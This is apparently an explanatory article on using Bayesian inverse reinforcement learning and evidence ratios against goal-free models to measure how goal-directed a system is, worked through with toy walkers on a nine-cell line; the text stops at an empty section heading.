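# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with simplicity priors as a measure of goal-directedness

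## Inferring rewards from behaviour with Bayes' rule

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent may be pursuing from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning starts with a prior probability for every reward function and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as the agent's actions are observed. Researchers developed it to teach machines by demonstration and to infer what people prefer. The same calculation may also help determine how far a system, such as a program, an animal or a trained network, pursues any goal at all. Priors that favour simple rewards matter for this use because, if any reward function is allowed, every behaviour is optimal for some reward.

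### An agent on a line of nine cells

The following invented example is small enough to work by hand. An agent starts in cell 5 of a line of nine cells, numbered 1 to 9 from left to right. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except that a move into the wall at either end leaves it where it is.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such an environment by its states (the nine cells), its actions (left and right) and its transition probabilities, which here are all zero or one. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "always step right" or "toss a coin". A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each state-action pair, and the observer models the agent as trying to accumulate these numbers. Later rewards usually count for less, and on the line each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9.

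Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends in cell 9 and nothing elsewhere. Staying in cell 9 for ever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The action value, written Q, is the expected total reward from taking an action now and acting well afterwards. From cell 5, the agent can reach cell 9 in four steps by moving right, so a step to the right has an action value of 10 × 0.9⁴, or 6.56. A step to the left delays the arrival by two steps, so its action value is 10 × 0.9⁶, or 5.31.

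In the inverse problem, an observer sees the agent step right four times, from cell 5 to cell 9, and tries to infer the reward. Several rewards explain the walk: a reward in cell 9, a penalty of 1 in every cell but the ninth, a reward that climbs steadily from left to right, or a reward of 1 in both cells 8 and 9. A constant reward also explains it, but only in the weak sense that it makes every policy optimal. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) expresses the optimality of a policy as a set of linear inequalities on the reward, and infinitely many rewards satisfy them, including constant ones.

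In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out that several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same point about the related setting where the agent's choices are random by design. Matching a policy fixes the reward only up to an equivalence class, and picking one member requires a convention, such as setting the reward of a chosen action to zero. Even the sign of a reward can be ambiguous. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) studied a three-by-three grid whose top right corner ends the episode. The expert heads for that corner, either because its reward is positive or because every other cell has a negative reward and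 reaching the corner avoids them. The inferred distribution for the corner's reward therefore runs from positive values to mildly negative ones.

### The model of 2007

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, met the ambiguity with a probability distribution over rewards in place of a single best guess. They begin with a model of noisy choice. Given a reward function R, the agent in state s takes action a with probability

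P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; R)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions open to the agent. An agent that chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational. The rationality parameter β (Ramachandran and Amir write α) sets how strongly a better action attracts it: at zero the agent picks at random, and at large values it nearly always takes the best action. Only gaps between action values matter. In cell 5, with the reward in cell 9, the gap is 1.25, and with β set to 1, purely for convenience, the agent steps right with probability 0.78. There is an oddity in the formula, which scores each action as if the agent will act perfectly from the next step on, although the same formula predicts that it will go on making mistakes.

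To get from one action to a whole record of behaviour, Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent's policy does not change over time and that the agent is not exploring, only trying to maximise its reward. The probability of the record O, given R, is then the product of the probabilities of the single actions. This product is the likelihood. A reward prior P(R) completes the model; it may be flat over a bounded range, or may favour rewards that are negligible in most states. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution over rewards after the behaviour has come in:

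P(R | O) = P(O | R) P(R) / P(O).

Suppose the prior gives probability one third to each of three reward functions on the line. The first gives a reward of 1 only in cell 9, the second only in cell 1, and the third in every cell. The agent steps right four times, and β is 1.

| Reward function | Likelihood of the four steps | Posterior | Product of the numerators alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in cell 9 | 0.433 | 0.867 | 2.8 × 10¹³ |
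| 1 in cell 1 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 8.7 × 10⁷ |
| 1 in every cell | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

The denominator P(O), called the evidence or marginal likelihood, makes the posterior sum to one. It is the probability of the observed actions averaged over the reward prior. Here it is the mean of the three likelihoods, 0.167. This average is easy to compute with three candidates, but if each of the nine cells can hold any real number, it becomes an integral over nine dimensions, which generally has no closed form.

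Ramachandran and Amir avoid computing the integral by using PolicyWalk, a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler. PolicyWalk starts at a random point on a fine grid over the space of reward functions and computes the optimal policy there. It then proposes a neighbouring reward at random and computes the action values of the current policy under it, which takes little computation because a fixed policy's action values are linear in the reward. If some action now has a higher value than the one the policy prescribes, the sampler updates the policy with a few steps of policy iteration, a standard method for solving MDPs. It moves to the new reward with probability equal to the posterior density there divided by the density at the old one, or with certainty if that ratio exceeds one; otherwise it stays at the old reward. P(O) is the same for both rewards, so it cancels from every ratio and PolicyWalk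 never computes it. Over a long run, the share of time the sampler spends at each reward approaches that reward's posterior probability.

This did not matter for Ramachandran and Amir's aims in 2007, which were to estimate the reward and to imitate the expert, because samples from the posterior are enough for both. The posterior mean is the best estimate of the reward under squared error, and they prove that the policy that is optimal for this mean also minimises an imitator's expected loss. On random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards and policies with clearly smaller errors than Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's earlier algorithm.

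Choi and Kim later showed that the posterior mean reward can fail to reproduce the observed behaviour. In a chain of five states, one action tends to move the agent right and the other always returns it to the left end. The true reward is 1 at the right end and 0.1 at the left, so moving right is optimal everywhere. They centred the prior on the true values and supplied optimal actions for every state, but the posterior mean still fell outside the set of rewards that make the observed policy optimal, and optimising it gave the wrong action in the leftmost state. The most probable reward did make the observed policy optimal. This is consistent with the theorem, since a policy can minimise expected loss without reproducing the observed behaviour. The mean fails here because it averages over many rewards that fit the behaviour badly, and the evidence is an average over the same rewards.

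### Later samplers

PolicyWalk is slow because each proposed reward may require solving a planning problem. ValueWalk, the sampler that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead proposes action values and calculates the reward that would produce them. The reward for an action is its action value minus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. The action values give the likelihood directly, and the reward gives the prior, with a correction for the change of variables. Every step is differentiable, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that follows the slope of the posterior to make long moves with a good chance of acceptance. On a grid of 9 cells, ValueWalk needed 0.20 seconds per effectively independent sample, compared with 0.86 for PolicyWalk. On 144 cells, ValueWalk needed 0.77 seconds and PolicyWalk needed 246. Statistical tests on the small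 grid, where the posteriors could be compared cell by cell, found no significant difference between them.

Both samplers remain in use. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses PolicyWalk where the rewards have a known structure and ValueWalk where each state has its own reward. It rejects an earlier variational method because its uncertainty estimates were unreliable. A variational method fits a distribution of convenient shape to the posterior instead of sampling from it. The newest one, QVIRL (Bajgar and colleagues, August 2026), fits a joint Gaussian distribution to the action values and learns from the raw pixels of Atari games, which is far beyond what a sampler can handle. On 100 random grids of 64 cells, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward in 90 per cent of states, compared with 52 per cent for the earlier variational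 method. Another line of work drops the assumption of a single expert. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) infers how many types of reward a group of demonstrators has. It sorted two types perfectly on a standard test, but with three types its accuracy was limited by how differently they behaved.

None of this work aims to report the evidence. QVIRL comes closest, because its training objective resembles the standard lower bound on the log evidence. But the standard bound averages the log probability of each action, whereas QVIRL averages the probability first and then takes the log, so its objective is not guaranteed to be below the log evidence.

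### The normaliser inside the likelihood

The model has a second normalising term, the denominator of the choice formula, Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; R)), which makes the probabilities of the actions in each state sum to one. Ramachandran and Amir write the likelihood of the whole record as an exponential of the summed action values divided by "the appropriate normalizing constant", and then fold that constant into the one in front of the posterior. But the denominator depends on R, so it does not cancel when two different rewards are compared.

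Their convergence proof also omits each step's denominator, taking the logarithm of the posterior to be only β times the summed action values. The theorem states that, for a flat prior on an MDP with N states and rewards of order at most 1/N, PolicyWalk comes within an error ε of the posterior in a number of steps of order N² log(1/ε). The theorem still seems to hold. With rewards this small, the logarithm of each step's denominator differs from a fixed number by at most the order of 1/N, so over about N observations the omitted terms vary by a bounded amount, which the proof's conditions allow.

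Inference, however, requires the denominators, as the last column of the table shows. Using the numerators alone favours a reward of 1 in every cell over the reward in cell 9 by a factor of about 8,500, whereas the correct likelihood favours cell 9 by a factor of seven. Adding 1 to the reward of every cell raises every action value by 10 and multiplies the four-step numerator by e⁴⁰, but doesn't change the agent's choices. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which is about inferring a designer's true aim from the reward the designer wrote down, describes the role of the analogous term as calibration. The term keeps the inference from preferring rewards that merely give everything a high value.

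Most later papers restore the sum over actions, which takes almost no computation when there are only a few actions. Choi and Kim already included it when they restated the 2007 model. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) likewise treats the model as a softmax policy, another name for the Boltzmann rule. ValueWalk and QVIRL also keep the sum and leave out only factors that do not depend on the reward.

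The same difficulty arises when the observer scores whole trajectories of a robot arm, because the sum in the normaliser becomes an integral over every path the arm could have taken. Statisticians call such problems doubly intractable. In *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, Hoegerman and Losey (2023) found that robotics researchers either ignore the normaliser, estimate it from sampled trajectories, or replace it with its largest value. Ignoring it is sound only if it is the same for every reward, which is rarely true. In their simplest example, a robot must learn whether a person wants a cup upright or on its side. Without the normaliser, and with β large, the robot always concludes that the cup should be upright, whatever the person shows it. In simulations with 100 artificial teachers per task, ignoring the normaliser gave the largest errors on all three tasks. Double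 Metropolis-Hastings, which draws an extra trajectory under each proposed reward so that the unknown normalisers cancel, gave the smallest errors.

That remedy works only for the posterior, which depends on the ratios between likelihoods. The evidence is an average of the likelihoods themselves, so each must be an actual probability for the evidence to be comparable with the probability another model gives to the same actions. The numerators in the table average about 8 × 10¹⁶. This is greater than 1, so it cannot be the probability of four steps, and comparing it with the 1/16 given by a coin-toss model would be meaningless.

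### From which goal to how much of one

A posterior over rewards assigns probabilities to possible goals even when the system has none. Suppose the agent on the line steps right, left, right and left again, and the prior contains only the rewards in cell 9 and cell 1. The posterior probabilities are 0.54 for cell 1 and 0.46 for cell 9, since they must sum to one whatever the agent does. Yet the four moves have a probability below 0.03 under either reward, compared with 0.0625 if the agent chose each move by tossing a coin. Measuring how goal-directed the agent is requires these probabilities of the moves, which the posterior leaves out.

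The usual reason for framing the question in terms of prediction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers someone playing against a chess computer too complicated to predict from its circuits or program. The player's best strategy is to work out the computer's most rational move, given the position and the aim of winning. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and he holds that something is an intentional system only relative to an observer who uses this strategy to predict or explain its behaviour. In the procedure described in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), the observer treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The observer starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises this downward where the behaviour requires it. In Bayesian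 inverse reinforcement learning, the reward corresponds to the desires and β to the downward revision of rationality. Beliefs are mostly missing, because the standard model assumes that the agent knows its environment.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that a score of this kind can measure only how well a formal model fits a system, so it is not an objective measure of the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of Dennett's idea, also allows that one system may be interpreted as an agent in many ways. Dennett had accepted much of this in 1981, including the possibility that two rival interpretations predict about equally well. He denied that this makes the matter subjective, because how well the intentional stance predicts is a fact, even though people can choose whether to adopt it. Dennett's position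 differs from Rajcic and Søgaard's mainly on whether a stated model's fit to a system counts as a fact about the system.

Successful prediction cannot be the only test of whether something has goals, however. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room. If we assume that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. But everyone already knew that, so the assumption adds nothing to our predictions. The same problem arises on the line of nine cells with an agent wired to step right wherever it is. Assuming a reward in cell 9 predicts its four moves fairly well, with a probability of 0.43, but the rule "always step right" predicts them with certainty and does not involve a goal.

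## Posterior mass and evidence as candidate scores

The most direct way to measure goal-directedness with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is to check how much the posterior concentrates on one reward, and there is a fair case for it. If a few actions move most of the probability onto one of many rewards, they must have carried information about which reward it is, and one might expect an aimless agent to leave the posterior spread out. If the favoured reward is also simple, such as a reward in a single cell of the line, nobody can object that the observer invented it to fit the behaviour.

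Goal recognition, which infers which of several known goals an agent is pursuing, already uses the posterior to compare candidate goals. The observer in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) rates how efficiently the observed actions serve each candidate goal, then normalises over the candidates, so that goals it would be rational to pursue get high probabilities. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) defines the task as selecting one goal from a finite set. This is sensible for a robot that knows a person wants one of six objects, but less so for an observer who is unsure whether the agent has a goal at all.

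### Two walkers on the line

Two walkers on the line of nine cells show how misleading the posterior can then be. The observer now places the agent in each cell except cell 5 and watches one step from each, for eight actions in all. Each of the nine cells is a candidate goal with prior probability 1/9. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose a step towards the goal is always worth one unit more than a step away, and β is ln 9. The Boltzmann rule then gives a step towards the goal a probability of 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. In the goal cell, neither step is better, so each has probability 0.5.

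The first walker always heads for cell 5, stepping right in cells 1 to 4 and left in cells 6 to 9. The second walker is erratic, stepping left in cells 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 9, and right in cells 4 and 7. The likelihood of a goal is the product of a factor of 0.9 for each step towards it, 0.1 for each step away and 0.5 for any step seen in the goal cell. For the first walker, the likelihood of cell 4 is 0.9⁷ × 0.5, or 0.239.

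| Goal cell | First walker: steps towards / away | Likelihood | Posterior | Erratic walker: steps towards / away | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 3 | 0.00033 | 0.000 | 5 / 2 | 0.002952 | 0.836 |
| 2 | 5 / 2 | 0.00295 | 0.003 | 4 / 3 | 0.000328 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 6 / 1 | 0.02657 | 0.027 | 3 / 4 | 0.000036 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 7 / 0 | 0.23915 | 0.247 | 3 / 4 | 0.000036 | 0.010 |
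| 5 | 8 / 0 | 0.43047 | 0.444 | 4 / 4 | 0.000066 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 7 / 0 | 0.23915 | 0.247 | 3 / 4 | 0.000036 | 0.010 |
| 7 | 6 / 1 | 0.02657 | 0.027 | 3 / 4 | 0.000036 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 5 / 2 | 0.00295 | 0.003 | 3 / 4 | 0.000036 | 0.010 |
| 9 | 4 / 3 | 0.00033 | 0.000 | 2 / 5 | 0.000004 | 0.001 |
| Sum | | 0.96847 | 1 | | 0.003532 | 1 |

Posterior mass ranks the erratic walker higher, with 0.84 on its best goal compared with 0.44 for the first walker, which makes no wrong steps. The first walker's posterior is spread out because cells 4 and 6 explain its steps nearly as well as cell 5 does. The erratic walker's posterior is concentrated on cell 1 because, although cell 1 explains its steps badly, every other cell explains them less than half as well. Scoring the walkers by the fall in the posterior's entropy doesn't fix this, since the erratic walker's steps supply 2.2 bits of information about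 the goal and the first walker's only 1.3.

The evidence reverses the order. The nine likelihoods average 0.96847/9 = 0.1076 for the first walker and 0.003532/9 = 0.00039 for the erratic one. An agent that tosses a coin in every cell produces any given pattern of eight steps with probability (1/2)⁸, or 0.0039. Dividing by this gives an evidence ratio of about 27.5 for the first walker and about 0.10 for the erratic one, so the nine-goal model predicts the first walker's steps better than coin tossing does and the erratic walker's steps worse.

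More data sharpen the disagreement. Suppose the observer places each walker in each of the eight cells three times, and it makes the same move from a given cell each time. The first walker's posterior on cell 5 rises to 0.74 and its evidence ratio to about 200,000. The erratic walker's posterior on cell 1 rises to 0.999, while its evidence ratio falls to 0.05. With further repetitions, the erratic walker's posterior on cell 1 would approach 1 and its evidence ratio would approach 0, because each pass adds evidence for cell 1 over the other goals and for the coin over cell 1.

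The same problem has arisen in practice in goal recognition. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, tested a widely used formula on a grid with three goals. Their agent sets off on an apparently optimal path to one goal, then walks in loops. With the formula at its more cautious setting, that goal's probability rose from 0.42 when the loops began to 0.48 on the tenth visit to the same spot, even though the behaviour had become more pointless. They proved that this happens whenever the observed actions become more wasteful by the same amount for every goal. The S-shaped curve the formula uses for its scores is partly responsible, and replacing it with a plain exponential stops the rise. But the posterior then stays constant however long the agent loops, because waste common to all goals cancels in the normalisation.

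The loops do affect the score before normalisation. Masters and Sardina therefore compute a separate rationality measure. For each goal, they divide the lowest plan cost by the lowest cost of a plan that includes the observed actions, then keep the highest of these ratios. The measure equals 1 for an agent on an optimal path to some goal and falls as the agent wastes effort with respect to all of them. When they used it to temper the posterior, the three goals had probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 on the tenth visit.

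Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that such methods infer which hypothesis is correct but not whether any of them is. Their robot arm carries a cup and can represent three things a person might care about, which are efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. They gave it a perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, which is not on that list. Because the robot infers β along with the goal, its posterior spread almost evenly over all the goals it could represent at the lowest values of β, a sign that none of them explained the demonstration. They warn that this check can fail, because a person may want something outside the robot's list and still behave in a way that resembles a slightly noisy pursuit of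 something on it. This becomes more likely as the list grows.

A posterior can measure goal-directedness if "no goal" is one of the hypotheses. If the coin-tosser has a prior probability of one half and the nine goals share the other half, the posterior odds that a walker has one of the goals equal the evidence ratio. The probability is then 27.5/28.5, or 0.97, for the first walker and 0.09 for the erratic one. Both walkers have the same priors, so this difference comes entirely from the evidence. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) bases its measure of agency on this step, with a much richer goal-free hypothesis than a coin.

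### The price of many possible goals

An observer who had suspected cell 5 from the start would have given the first walker a much higher score. If cell 5 is the only possible goal, the walker's steps have a probability of 0.430, 110 times their probability under the coin. Averaging over all nine goals lowers this ratio to 27.5, because the average includes eight other goals, most of which predicted different steps.

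Bayes' rule, rearranged, gives the size of the cut exactly:

evidence ratio = (likelihood ratio of the goal) × (prior of the goal) / (posterior of the goal).

For cell 5 this is 110.2 × 0.111 / 0.444 = 27.5. The penalty is a factor of four, and it can't exceed nine, the value it would take if the posterior were entirely on cell 5. It stays below nine because the near misses, cells 4 and 6, together supply almost half of the evidence. Posterior mass measures how much of the evidence comes from one goal, but the likelihood ratio has to be calculated separately. For the erratic walker, cell 1 has a likelihood ratio of only 0.76, so even an observer who had named cell 1 in advance would have predicted the moves better by assuming a coin toss decided each one.

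This penalty arises automatically because the observer must divide a total probability of one among the goals before seeing the behaviour. A model with 900 candidate goals instead of nine can therefore lose a factor of up to 900. As with any reward prior, it matters a good deal whether the observer divides the probability evenly or favours some goals.

Scoring each walker by its best-fitting goal, without the penalty, overstates goal-directedness because some goal will often fit by luck. Over all 256 possible patterns of eight steps, the best goal's likelihood ratio averages about 4.1, so a coin-tosser would on average score about four times as high as it should. With the penalty, the average is exactly 1.

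### How often a coin-tosser scores well

That last claim holds for any set of goals and any prior, and the proof takes two lines. Write x for a pattern of steps, P(x | g) for its probability under goal g, and w(g) for the prior on g. The average of the evidence ratio over the 256 patterns is

(1/256) Σ_x [ Σ_g w(g) P(x | g) ] / (1/256) = Σ_g w(g) Σ_x P(x | g) = Σ_g w(g) = 1.

The two factors of 1/256 cancel. The inner sum is 1 because the probabilities of all the patterns under any single goal add up to 1. The final sum is 1 because the prior probabilities of the goals also add up to 1.

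The expected Bayes factor in favour of a false hypothesis is 1, whatever the sample size, and this holds for hypotheses of any kind, including goals. Sekulovski, Marsman and Wagenmakers (2024), in *A Good check on the Bayes factor*, trace the result to Alan Turing through his colleague Jack Good and use it to catch programming errors. A researcher simulates many data sets under one hypothesis, computes the Bayes factor in favour of the other, and checks that the mean is close to 1. The same check would work for code that computes evidence ratios for goals, but the mean depends on rare outcomes with enormous Bayes factors, which a simulation can miss. In their coin-tossing example, even 100,000 simulated data sets from a fair coin did not bring the mean to 1 when each set held many tosses. On the line there are only 256 patterns, so one can list them all instead of simulating.

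*A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) states that if non-negative numbers average at most 1, then at most a fraction 1/t of them can be t or more. So at most one pattern in k can have an evidence ratio of k or more. For example, at most nine of the 256 patterns can have a ratio of 27.5 or more.

The full list shows how cautious this bound is. Only the first walker's pattern reaches 27.5. The next highest score is 16.7, shared by two patterns that turn round one cell too early or too late. Only 48 of the 256 patterns score above 1, so a coin-tosser gets a ratio below 1 about four times in five. The average is 1 only because a few patterns score very high.

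*Safe Testing* (2019) explains such a ratio as the payout, in dollars, of a one-dollar bet. If the agent tosses coins, the bettor can't expect to profit, so a payout of $27.50 gives some reason to doubt that it does. The error guarantee still holds if the bettor decides to gather more data after seeing the result, which matters to an observer who keeps watching an agent because its behaviour has begun to look purposeful.

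*E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) gives a matching bound in the other direction. If the favoured hypothesis is true, the probability of a Bayes factor of b or less is at most b. A walker that had one of the nine goals, chosen at random, and stepped towards it nine times in ten would score as low as the erratic walker at most about one time in ten. The erratic walker's eight steps are therefore some evidence against the nine goals, but not overwhelming evidence.

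Both guarantees are narrow. The first protects only against mistaking a fair coin for a goal-seeker. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) notes that a Bayes factor averages 1 under a single null distribution, but that with a family of null distributions it generally averages 1 only over the whole family, weighted by the family's prior. It can average far more under particular members. On the line, the agent wired to step right wherever it is gets an evidence ratio of 7.7 against the coin in every test. Only a richer goal-free model, one that includes fixed habits, can prevent this agent from being counted as a goal-seeker.

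### Strength of evidence and strength of purpose

In the example above, the ratio rises from 27.5 after eight observed steps to 200,000 after 24, although the walker is the same. The longer observation gives the observer stronger grounds for confidence, but it doesn't make the walker more goal-directed.

Bayes factors from separate observations multiply, so Good preferred their logarithm, which he called the weight of evidence, as Sekulovski and colleagues recount. Logarithms add, and they are symmetric between the two hypotheses. Bayes factors of 10 and 1/10 cancel as evidence, but their mean is 5.05, while their logarithms average zero. The sum of the logarithms grows as long as successive observations keep favouring the same hypothesis. *A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior* finds the same pattern in ordinary experiments, where the expected Bayes factor rises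 with sample size whenever the true effect is above zero, however small.

A weak goal-seeker can therefore outscore a perfect one. Suppose a walker steps towards cell 5 only 60 per cent of the time, and the observer correctly assumes this level of rationality. If 600 of 1,000 steps taken outside cell 5 go towards that cell, the evidence ratio is more than 60 million, even after the largest possible penalty for nine goals. The first walker, which made no errors in eight steps, has a ratio of 27.5.

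The same share of successes can favour different hypotheses at different sample sizes. *This behavior strikes us as ideal* poses an exam question about a coin that is either fair or has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Three heads in five tosses favour the fair coin by 1.9 to 1, and 18 in 30 favour it by 2.5 to 1. Extending the calculation at 60 per cent heads puts the two hypotheses about level at 100 tosses and the biased coin ahead by nearly 5 to 1 at 200. When the alternative hypothesis is vague, it takes a lot of data to show that a small tendency is real. Likewise, an observer with a vague idea of an agent's goal may at first mistake a weak but real purpose for chance.

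Orseau and colleagues give an example from a grid world in which a triangle moves among coloured balloons. When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the odds that it is pursuing a balloon rather than merely reacting to its surroundings are about 940 to 1. When it takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which it could have reached in 36, the odds are about 98,000 to 1. The blue balloon is hard to reach, so even a clumsy success is difficult to explain without a goal. The odds are right as a measure of confidence that the triangle has a goal, but as a ranking of how single-mindedly it pursues its goals, they wrongly place the indirect journey above the direct one.

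Dividing the log of the ratio by the number of decisions gives a score closer to a degree of goal-directedness. For the first walker this is ln 27.5 / 8 = 0.41 after one pass and 0.51 after three. It approaches ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, because the penalty for nine goals is at most ln 9, or 2.2, in total and is spread over more decisions as the walk continues. The walker that heads for its goal 60 per cent of the time has a long-run average of 0.02 under its own best model. This score ranks the two walkers as most people would expect, and further observation no longer inflates it.

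However, dividing by the number of steps discards information about confidence. If the goal is known to be cell 5, a single step to the right in cell 4 scores 0.59, the same as a million steps in the right direction. Averaging over the nine goals helps somewhat, lowering the score for that single step to 0.16. *Bayesian evaluation of informative hypotheses in cluster-randomized trials* recommends considering the size of an effect as well as the evidence for it, especially in large samples, where trivial effects can look impressive. For goals, that would mean reporting both the total and the average. The choice between them hardly matters in goal recognition. Elhadad and colleagues average their score over time steps, but every candidate goal has the same number of steps, so the same goal scores highest either way.

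The average also depends on which decisions the observer counts. Eight more steps in cell 5, where a walker that wants to be there has no reason to prefer one action to another, would halve the first walker's score for that goal from 0.59 to 0.29, even though the walker would be no less devoted to it. The number of available actions also limits the average, to ln 2 (0.69) with two actions and ln 4 (1.39) with four. The observer could count only the decisions that make a difference to the goal, but identifying them requires knowing the goal, which the observer is trying to infer.

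In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which finds the best-fitting goal without using a prior over goals and sums the predictive gain over all decisions instead of averaging it. They accept that larger decision problems allow higher scores, and interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Under this interpretation, a low score means only that the variables the observer chose to look at supply little evidence.

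The erratic walker's eight steps, for example, are all optimal for an agent that gets a reward of 1.2 in cell 1, 2.1 in cell 5 and 1 in each of cells 7 and 8, if each step of delay again multiplies rewards by 0.9. The walker's ratio of 0.10 is evidence against the nine single-cell goals but not against this multi-cell reward. An observer could add such rewards to the list, but there are a great many of them, and each would need a share of the prior probability.

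## The odds that a system is an agent rather than a device

Adding more goals improves only the goal-based side of the comparison. The goal-free side has so far been a model that picks actions by coin toss, which predicts behavior so poorly that even a system wired to step right seems goal-directed by comparison. Orseau and colleagues replace this model with a large family of goal-free models, which they call devices. A device description states directly how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, whereas an agent description names a goal.

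Any system can be described as an agent or as a device, and the better description is the one that predicts its behaviour better, allowing for the description's complexity. Orseau and colleagues take three examples from Dennett. Someone who thinks a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the parabola directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer. The policy network of the go program AlphaGo is entirely reactive, but it plays well even without searching ahead. "It wants to win at go" is a shorter description than one of the network's mechanism, which is mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights.

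### Two mixtures with equal prior odds

For each kind of description the observer builds a mixture, an average over many models weighted by their prior probabilities. Write y for the system's actions and x for its observations. Each device d has a weight w(d), and each goal u has a weight w(u):

M_device(y | x) = Σ_d w(d) P(y | x, d)

M_agent(y | x) = Σ_u w(u) P(y | x, u)

Orseau and colleagues give each mixture a prior probability of one half. Bayes' rule then gives

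P(agent | y, x) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

The ratio M_agent / M_device is the same evidence ratio used for the walkers on the line, but with a stronger alternative hypothesis in the denominator. In principle, the mixtures could cover every computable device and every computable goal, which would limit how far the odds can favour an agent, but the experiments use much smaller families of devices and goals.

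This calculation treats the two descriptions as rival hypotheses, whereas *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) holds that they are different kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective and expect it to vary with the observer's background knowledge. A probability of 0.9 for "agent" means that the observer's goal models gave the behaviour nine times the probability that the device models did, not that there is a nine-in-ten chance that the system contains some hidden property.

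### Averaging over the error rate

The agents in this model are mostly optimal. With probability 1 − ε an agent takes one of the best actions for its goal, and with probability ε it takes one of the others. Within each group, every action is equally likely. This is a version of the ε-greedy rule common in reinforcement learning. The observer does not know ε, so Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1 with equal weight.

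The average has a closed form. Suppose the agent takes T actions, and k of them are best for goal u. For a fixed ε, their probability is

P(y | x, u, ε) = C × (1 − ε)^k × ε^(T−k).

The factor C covers the even choice within each group. Each best action contributes one over the number of best actions available at that step, and each mistake contributes one over the number of other actions. C does not contain ε, so it stays outside the integral, and what remains is a standard Beta function:

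∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^k ε^(T−k) dε = k! (T − k)! / (T + 1)! = 1 / [(T + 1) × (T choose k)].

Before the walk begins, every number of best actions from 0 to T is equally probable, which accounts for the factor T + 1. For any given number of best actions, every order of best actions and mistakes is also equally probable.

The walker that always heads for cell 5 took the best step eight times out of eight, so under that goal its steps now have a probability of 1/9, or 0.111. The probability was 0.430 when the observer knew that the walker makes one error in ten. Not knowing the error rate lowers the evidence ratio against the coin from 27.5 to 7.5, averaged over all nine goals and still counting each step in a goal cell as a coin toss.

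Giving every ε equal weight also means including agents with ε near 1, which almost never take a best action and so behave as if they were avoiding their goal. On the line, where each cell offers only two moves, a path with two steps towards a goal and five away is as probable as one with five towards and two away. A walker that reliably moves away from cell 1 therefore counts, oddly, as seeking cell 1 with a very high error rate.

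A Boltzmann-rational agent is less likely to make a mistake when the mistake would lose more reward. With a reward in cell 9 and β set to 1, it steps right with probability 0.61 in cell 1, where the reward is distant and a wrong step loses little, and with probability 0.85 in cell 8. An ε-greedy agent has the same error rate in both cells and is as likely to make a ruinous mistake as a trivial one, which describes most fallible agents poorly. But ε-greedy predictions depend only on which actions are best, so multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change them, whereas it would make a Boltzmann-rational agent choose the best action much more often.

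The two rules also differ in how they represent random behavior. A Boltzmann agent with β at zero chooses evenly among all actions. An agent with ε at 1 does the same under the usual ε-greedy rule, because its random choices can include the best action. Orseau and colleagues exclude the best actions from the random choice to get the closed form. With four actions, their agent chooses evenly only if ε is 3/4 in states with one best action and 1/2 in states with two, so no single value of ε makes it choose evenly in every state.

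### A triangle among balloons

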